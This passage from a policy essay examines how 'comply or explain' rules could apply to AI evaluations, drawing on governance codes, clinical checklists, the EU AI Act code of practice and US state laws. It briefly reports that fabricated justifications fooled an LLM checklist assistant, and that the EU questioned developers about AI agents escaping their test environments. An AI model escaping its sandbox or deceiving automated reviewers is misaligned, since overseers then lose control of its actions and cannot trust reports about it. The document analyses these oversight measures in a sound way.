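The authors' changes are more revealing than their opinions of the tool. In 40 cases they submitted the same paper twice, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications and only 6 planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. Three of the resubmissions changed the answer on error bars from "no" to "yes". Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, so it isn't clear whether those three papers gained any error bars.

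The assistant was also easy to fool. When Goldberg and colleagues used AI to rewrite the justifications, including with fabricated content, the assistant's assessments became significantly more lenient. Current models would probably spot more errors than GPT-4 did, but they would also write more convincing excuses. A regulator that screens departure statements automatically should therefore give the software the evaluation's logs and files as well as the developer's account.

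### When does an explanation tell readers anything?

In all three fields, people filled in forms that few others used. British companies kept the same stock phrases for years because investors didn't object, and *PLOS ONE* collected checklists without comparing them with the papers. A duty to explain AI evaluations therefore needs a named reader, such as an auditor, a government institute or a large customer, who is expected to respond.

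The reader also has to be able to impose a cost. Suppose a developer gains $G$ from a false explanation, a checker exposes it with probability $q$, and exposure costs the developer $C$. Lying pays unless

$$qC>G .$$

In the COMPare study, one of 58 misreported trials got a formal correction of its outcomes. If corrections were the only penalty and happened at that rate, each would have to harm the trialists more than 58 times as much as misreporting benefited them in order to deter it. A published critical letter also penalizes trialists somewhat, which is a good reason to publish criticism even when it doesn't lead to a correction.

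A checker doesn't need to examine everything. Suppose a model report covers 40 evaluations, and the developer has given false explanations for four of them. An auditor who picks 10 of the 40 at random and checks them thoroughly has a 70 percent chance of examining at least one of the four:

$$1-\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}}\approx0.70 .$$

If each check takes one to seven hours, as in COMPare, the audit would take 10 to 70 hours. AI evaluations may take longer to check than clinical trials, especially if the auditor has to read agents' logs. The developer mustn't know in advance which 10 the auditor will choose.

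Both checks depend on the reasons being specific. An auditor can verify that three directors joined last year, or that one attempt at a task cost $40,000, but can't show that a company was wrong to consider something unnecessary. Specific reasons also vary more, which Arcot and colleagues treated as a sign of quality. If 20 developers write that repeated runs were "too resource-intensive", readers learn almost nothing about any of them.

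### Would a floor become a ceiling?

Developers that now do more than the 27 practices might cut back once they can claim to meet an agreed minimum. The medical evidence is somewhat reassuring, since Turner and colleagues found no sign that endorsing CONSORT made reporting less complete. But the studies they pooled measured only items on the checklist, so they could not have shown whether authors stopped reporting something useful that wasn't on it.

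More British companies came to meet the code's minimum requirements, but there is little evidence of what they did beyond them. Among the eight provisions, compliance rose most on the two that were new or stricter than in the previous code. The share of companies with contracts of a year or less for executive directors rose from 35 to 80 percent, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57 to 92 percent. A minimum requirement changes practice most when many people don't already meet it. For AI evaluations, basic reporting is such a requirement, since most published results omit settings such as temperature. Registering a decision rule would be another, but the panel left it out.

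The ceiling objection is therefore plausible but largely untested. The usual remedy is to raise the minimum requirements as practice improves, as the British code did in 2004 when it tightened its requirements for independent directors. Researchers could test the objection by recording what developers do beyond the 27 practices, now and again in two years.

### Good forms and bad tests

The evidence supports another objection much more strongly, that checklists reward evaluators for good paperwork instead of valid measurement. At NeurIPS, authors lengthened their checklist justifications. Animal researchers filled in ARRIVE checklists, but their papers hardly changed. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), an opinion paper on machine-learning conferences, argues that even honest answers can mislead, because reviewers often take the presence of code as proof that a result is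 reproducible. Code lets others get the same numbers, but it doesn't show that an independent team would reach the same finding with its own implementation.

An AI evaluation could fail in the same way. The company with the biology test could publish its code, all 100 questions, a confidence interval and a complete list of departures, and the questions could still measure memory for textbooks. Two of the agreed practices are about defining the construct and stating the claim, but an evaluator can write a paragraph under each without improving any of the questions.

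Defenders of checklists can answer that a well-documented bad test is easier to criticise than a poorly documented one. Navaie makes this argument for his own proposed code for safety research, which aims to make claims auditable and explicitly doesn't certify that any system is safe. It is a good argument if critics exist and have time to read the documentation. It also implies that nobody should turn the list into a score or a badge, because a buyer who sees "26 of 27 practices followed" will probably read it as a grade, even if skipping the remaining practice made the test meaningless.

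The form can also focus more on whether the evaluation is sound. A reviewer could ask for one piece of evidence that the score tracks the developer's stated construct, such as how people with real laboratory skill did on the questions, instead of accepting the developer's description. CONSORT's clearest gains were in the reporting of allocation concealment and random sequence generation, which protect a trial from bias. Even for these features, the studies show only that more papers described them, not that more trials had them.

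### Old rules for new methods

Technical advice on AI evaluations goes out of date quickly. CONSORT went five years between its first two versions and nine before the next. A checklist updated on that schedule would be too slow to guide the choice of cyber tests, because the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every few months. Adding more detail for special cases can also lead to mistakes, as when participants in WebCONSORT chose the wrong checklist extensions.

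Most of the 27 practices are too general to become outdated that quickly. Evaluators will still have to define what they are measuring and keep logs after today's benchmarks fall out of use. The details that do change, such as how to configure an agent's scaffold, can go in separate guidance with version numbers.

The right to explain is supposed to answer the rest of the objection, because an evaluator with a better method can depart from the list and say so. British companies rarely used that freedom well. In their sample, Arcot and colleagues found only one company that stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific reason that wasn't temporary. So the objection still partly applies to a flexible list if readers treat every departure as a fault.

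To find out where flexibility is worth having, Arcot and colleagues divided the number of specific explanations for departing from each provision by the number of departures with no explanation. A high ratio means that companies often have real reasons to differ. They thought little would be lost by making a provision compulsory if its ratio was low and nearly every company already complied. After a year of published departures, the organisers of the AI list could calculate the same ratio for all 27 practices. They would probably need to rewrite the practices that evaluators skip for many different, checkable reasons and enforce those that evaluators skip without explanation.

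### Can small evaluators afford it?

In Britain, the 100 largest companies complied more often than the others in the study. Large AI developers would probably have the same advantage because, unlike a nonprofit with three staff, they can hire people to write documentation and pay for repeated runs.

However, explaining why a requirement was not met takes far less time and money than meeting it. Suppose the nonprofit has two weeks, or about 240 hours of staff time, for one evaluation. The agreed sub-items might take about six hours, or 2.5 percent of that time. Hiring ten penetration testers for eight hours each at $150 an hour would cost $12,000, which the nonprofit may not have. Under a comply-or-explain rule, it can skip the human comparison, say why and make no claim about human performance, whereas a strict requirement would keep it from publishing at all.

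As UK AISI summarises it, the French institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing, access or expertise to start from the decision. This helps the nonprofit decide what to skip. If a hospital only needs to know whether a model ever recommends a fatal dose, the nonprofit should spend its two weeks trying to make the model do so. One confirmed case would answer the question, without a precise failure rate or a human baseline. If the nonprofit finds no such case, it needs to be much more careful, and the advice is to make the limitations clear in the report.

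The cost objection is still partly right, because a small evaluator's report will contain more departures than a large company's. Readers who count departures will trust the report less, even if the small evaluator asked better questions and has no stake in the result. They should ask instead whether a departure could have changed the conclusion.

Checking may be harder to fund than reporting. Goldacre and colleagues had planned to continue monitoring journals, but gave up because of the workload and because most of their letters were rejected. The organisations best placed to check developers' explanations are often small and struggle to pay for their own tests. Funders who want explanations to be worth writing should also pay for the time it takes to read them.

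## Who can require a developer to comply or explain?

The organisers of the AI Evaluation Consensus can ask a developer to explain why it skipped a practice, but they can't penalise it for ignoring them. Governments, customers and auditors can impose penalties. They can require a particular evaluation practice, disclosure of what the developer did, or a reason for what it left out. A rule may include only one of these requirements. For example, a law that requires the biology company to publish its score doesn't oblige it to explain why it tried only one prompt.

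### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The part of the code that covers these models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

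Under the code, signatories must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, with internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that carry over to conditions outside it) and reproducibility. Their elicitation must at least match what a relevant attacker could manage. Evaluators must also have adequate time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, so a shorter test, such as the four business days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, isn't automatically a breach.

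The code is stricter than "comply or explain" on elicitation. If an attacker would use a search engine and the biology company tested its model without one, the company has not complied, whatever explanation it gives. The code is looser on uncertainty, because it lists large samples, statistical power and repeated runs only as examples of how to show internal validity. A signatory could therefore leave out a confidence interval and show internal validity another way.

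Signatories must also send a detailed model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. It covers all the relevant results, how the company elicited and scored them, and how they compare with human baselines where that applies. The company includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose 12 of the 100 biology questions had timed out and the company had counted them as wrong. The chance that five random samples would include at least one of them is

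$$1-\frac{\binom{88}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}\approx0.48 .$$

The AI Office can ask for more samples, which it would probably need to do to find faults of this kind reliably.

The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards. The code doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed, so outside readers still can't tell whether a missing step was skipped or just not reported.

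### Where the code asks for reasons

The code's rule on outside testing is its closest equivalent to "comply or explain" for evaluations. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model, or justify in the model report why they didn't. The only accepted reasons are that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or that the signatory failed to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

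A company that relies on the second reason must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This usefully adds to an ordinary duty to explain, because the omission affects the release decision as well as the paperwork.

Signatories must also keep a justification for their choice of methods and give it to the AI Office on request. In their regular reviews, they record each time they failed to follow their own safety framework, and why. They may replace a listed security measure if they justify the alternative, but no similar clause covers evaluation requirements.

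The code contains part of the advance plan that the Delphi panel left out of its minimum requirements. Signatories define measurable risk levels in their framework, confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office a copy within five business days. In the model report, they state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore compare the release decision with an earlier rule. But a company may already know its test results when it confirms the framework, so this safeguard is weaker than pre-registration.

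### Companies that stay outside the code

A company can refuse to sign the code of practice, but under Article 55(2) of the European Union's AI Act it must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", unless it follows a harmonised European standard. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects such companies to explain how their measures meet the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code's measures.

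This amounts to comply or explain for the code as a whole. If a company had its own staff test a model for cyber risks instead of hiring outsiders, it would use its gap analysis to name the code's requirement, describe the internal tests and argue that they satisfy the Act equally well. "We had no budget for external evaluators" would explain the gap, but it wouldn't show that the company had complied with the Act. Under the 27 practices, the same explanation could be acceptable if the company also weakened its claim.

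The explanation goes to the Commission, so investors, customers and researchers may never see it. Companies that don't sign the code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce inspectors, but it encourages companies to sign even when they have a better method. British companies similarly found it easier to comply than to explain.

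### What changed in August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a page on the Act's penalties, it can fine a company for an intentional or negligent infringement, or for failing to supply requested information properly. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of $T$ euros, the maximum is

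$$F_{\max}=\max(0.03\,T,\ 15\text{ million}) .$$

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a maximum fine of 3 percent would be €600 million. If a false account of a test saved the company €30 million by avoiding a delayed release, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of being caught and fined was above 5 percent. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and the chance would then have to be higher.

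The power to evaluate a model may matter more than the fines, because it lets the European Commission check a company's explanation. For example, if the biology company reported that a second prompt would have made no difference, the Commission could run the model with one. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, covers how companies must grant access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. When it orders access, the Commission can set a time limit and minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond.

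The European Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to send formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and lists independent external evaluations among their subjects. In September, a Commission spokesman spoke publicly of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

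On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the Act obliges companies to use outside experts to test very capable models. Her statement is firmer than the code, which allows two exceptions, and suggests that a company that hasn't signed the code would need a strong case for testing a model without outside experts.

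The Commission was still gathering information in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from three civil-society groups, which objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results. The EU already has the legal power to do this, so the shortage the groups describe is of staff and expertise. The code's drafting chairs had raised the same concern in 2025, when they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

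### American states: follow your own framework

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of frontier models. DLA Piper (2026) describes state laws of this kind as an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency. These laws mostly require a developer to write and publish its own rules and report what it found.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry-agreed best practices, but it chooses which ones to use. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and report how far third-party evaluators were involved. If it redacts one of these documents, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can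 without revealing the secret. This duty to explain does not cover tests the developer skipped.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar transparency duties. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under SB 315, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must also disclose their risk assessments, the results and the extent of third-party involvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor reports whether the developer complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can see unredacted versions of published material, so a company can't hide a failure from the auditor by redacting it.

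Such an audit is closer to checking a company against its own plan than against a shared checklist. If a developer promises in its framework to do at least 50 runs of every cyber test but does only 20, the auditor should report the shortfall. If it promises only "appropriate testing", 20 runs may well comply. Developers that expect an audit therefore have a reason to write vague promises, and the Illinois law could make frameworks less informative unless regulators or customers insist on detail.

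Two other Californian measures concern the people who check developers. SB 813, whose chaptered text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations from January 2027. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, so no developer has to submit a model. The April 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) dealt with the enrolment of AI auditors. A list of enrolled auditors could help a buyer find one, but it wouldn't specify which evaluation practices the auditor should expect.

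Federal law has no equivalent set of duties, though the politics may be changing. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

### What the companies have promised

The reported commitments in the voluntary White House accord don't specify how to run an evaluation or require companies to explain skipped steps. The six companies could still choose to adopt the 27 practices as they prepare their minimum internal standards, which are due by January 2027.

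The leaders of several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also publicly backed embedding outside evaluators. Within a week of the first such posts, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions that would make the arrangement credible. Besides independence from the company, the letter's signatories want each developer to:

- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements
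- give them the same access as its own senior risk staff
- let them speak directly to the board
- protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering
- allow them to publish, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material

The last condition allows the company to remove text only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It does not require the company to state which interest each deletion protects. The signatories want conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced", and name AEF-1 as an example.

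Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluation results useful once companies have promised access. The distinction in its title is sound, because an evaluator could work inside the company, see every internal log, and still test a model with only one prompt and 20 questions. The resulting score would be no more precise than an outsider's score on the same test. Access can even make a weak test more misleading, because readers may assume that an evaluator inside the company was thorough.

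Good methods don't make up for inadequate access either. The intrusion team could follow all 27 practices and still be testing a version of the model that the developer never intended to release. An embedded evaluator's report should therefore state the terms of access, which AEF-1 covers, and any departures from good evaluation practice, which the 27 practices could cover.

### Does any of these rules cite the 27 practices?

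None of the European code, SB 53 or the Illinois law appears to require developers to follow the list or explain departures from it. The code and SB 53 date from 2025, before the list existed. Illinois enacted its law a month after the organisers announced the list, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which names no particular text. The code mentions the international network of government institutes, but as a possible source of information about risks, not as an authority on how to test for them.

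| Source | Demands a particular evaluation practice? | Demands disclosure? | Demands a reason for an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for signatories | Yes, mostly as broad standards | Full report to the AI Office; at most a summary for the public | Yes, if there was no external evaluation |
| AI Act, Article 55(2), for companies outside the code | Any adequate alternative | To the Commission | In effect, through an account such as a gap analysis |
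| California SB 53 | No; the developer writes its own framework | Yes, to the public | For redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, to the public | No general duty for skipped tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but an annual audit from 2028 | Yes, with an auditor's report | The auditor reports failures to comply |
| California SB 813 | No; voluntary | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No set format for evaluations | No |

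### How the list could gain force without a new law

The easiest route is probably through developers' own frameworks. A company covered by SB 53 could state in its framework that it follows the 27 practices or publishes its reasons for departing from them. It would then have a legal duty to do so, and in Illinois an auditor would check whether it had. If one company made this commitment, customers might ask why its competitors had not. But no company has to make it, and a lawyer might advise against making a voluntary list enforceable.

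Auditors could adopt the checklist themselves by routinely asking developers for a list of departures from it. An auditor has to judge the evidence behind a developer's claim that it followed its framework, and the list could be part of that evidence. The phrase "best practices" in the Illinois law doesn't automatically bring in a checklist for people who run evaluations, because it describes how the auditor works. If the large audit firms all asked for the list, developers would prepare it in advance. However, the firms would have to agree on this while competing for the same clients, and a developer could choose the firm that asks for the least.

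Customers can demand more through contracts. A hospital group buying a model could require the seller to explain any practice skipped in the evaluations it relies on, and could reserve the right to end the contract if the explanation proves false. This would penalize false explanations without a regulator. Government departments can more easily insist on such terms because they buy in large volumes. A small firm that rents access to a frontier model for $200 a month usually has to accept the developer's terms.

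An insurer could offer a lower premium to developers that publish their departures. Completing the checklist for a report with 40 evaluations would take about 240 hours, which would cost $36,000 at $150 an hour. A 2 percent discount on an annual premium of $2 million would save the developer $40,000. Insurers have some interest in the field, and a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company signed the letter on embedded evaluators. But an insurer needs evidence that developers with good explanations cause fewer losses, and nobody has that evidence for the 27 practices. A catastrophe would also probably exceed the limits of any policy.

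A formal standards body could give the list the most legal weight. In the EU, a company that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers, but signing the code doesn't provide that presumption. The European Commission describes the code as a temporary tool until such standards exist, and may write common specifications itself if the standards are late or unsatisfactory. The Delphi panel's percentages would not be enough to make the list a standard, because a standards body's own members draft and vote on its standards. The body might also replace "follow or explain" with fixed requirements, which are easier to certify but leave less room for better methods.

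The AI Office could act sooner. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that external evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, and the AI Office may work with evaluators on a common approach. It could start from the 27 practices, but the code defines a best practice as one accepted "amongst providers" of these models. Support from academics, auditors and regulators therefore doesn't count, and the panel's industry group mixed frontier developers with other firms. The code also requires evaluations to be state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, so a developer that followed all 27 practices could still fall short of its European obligations.
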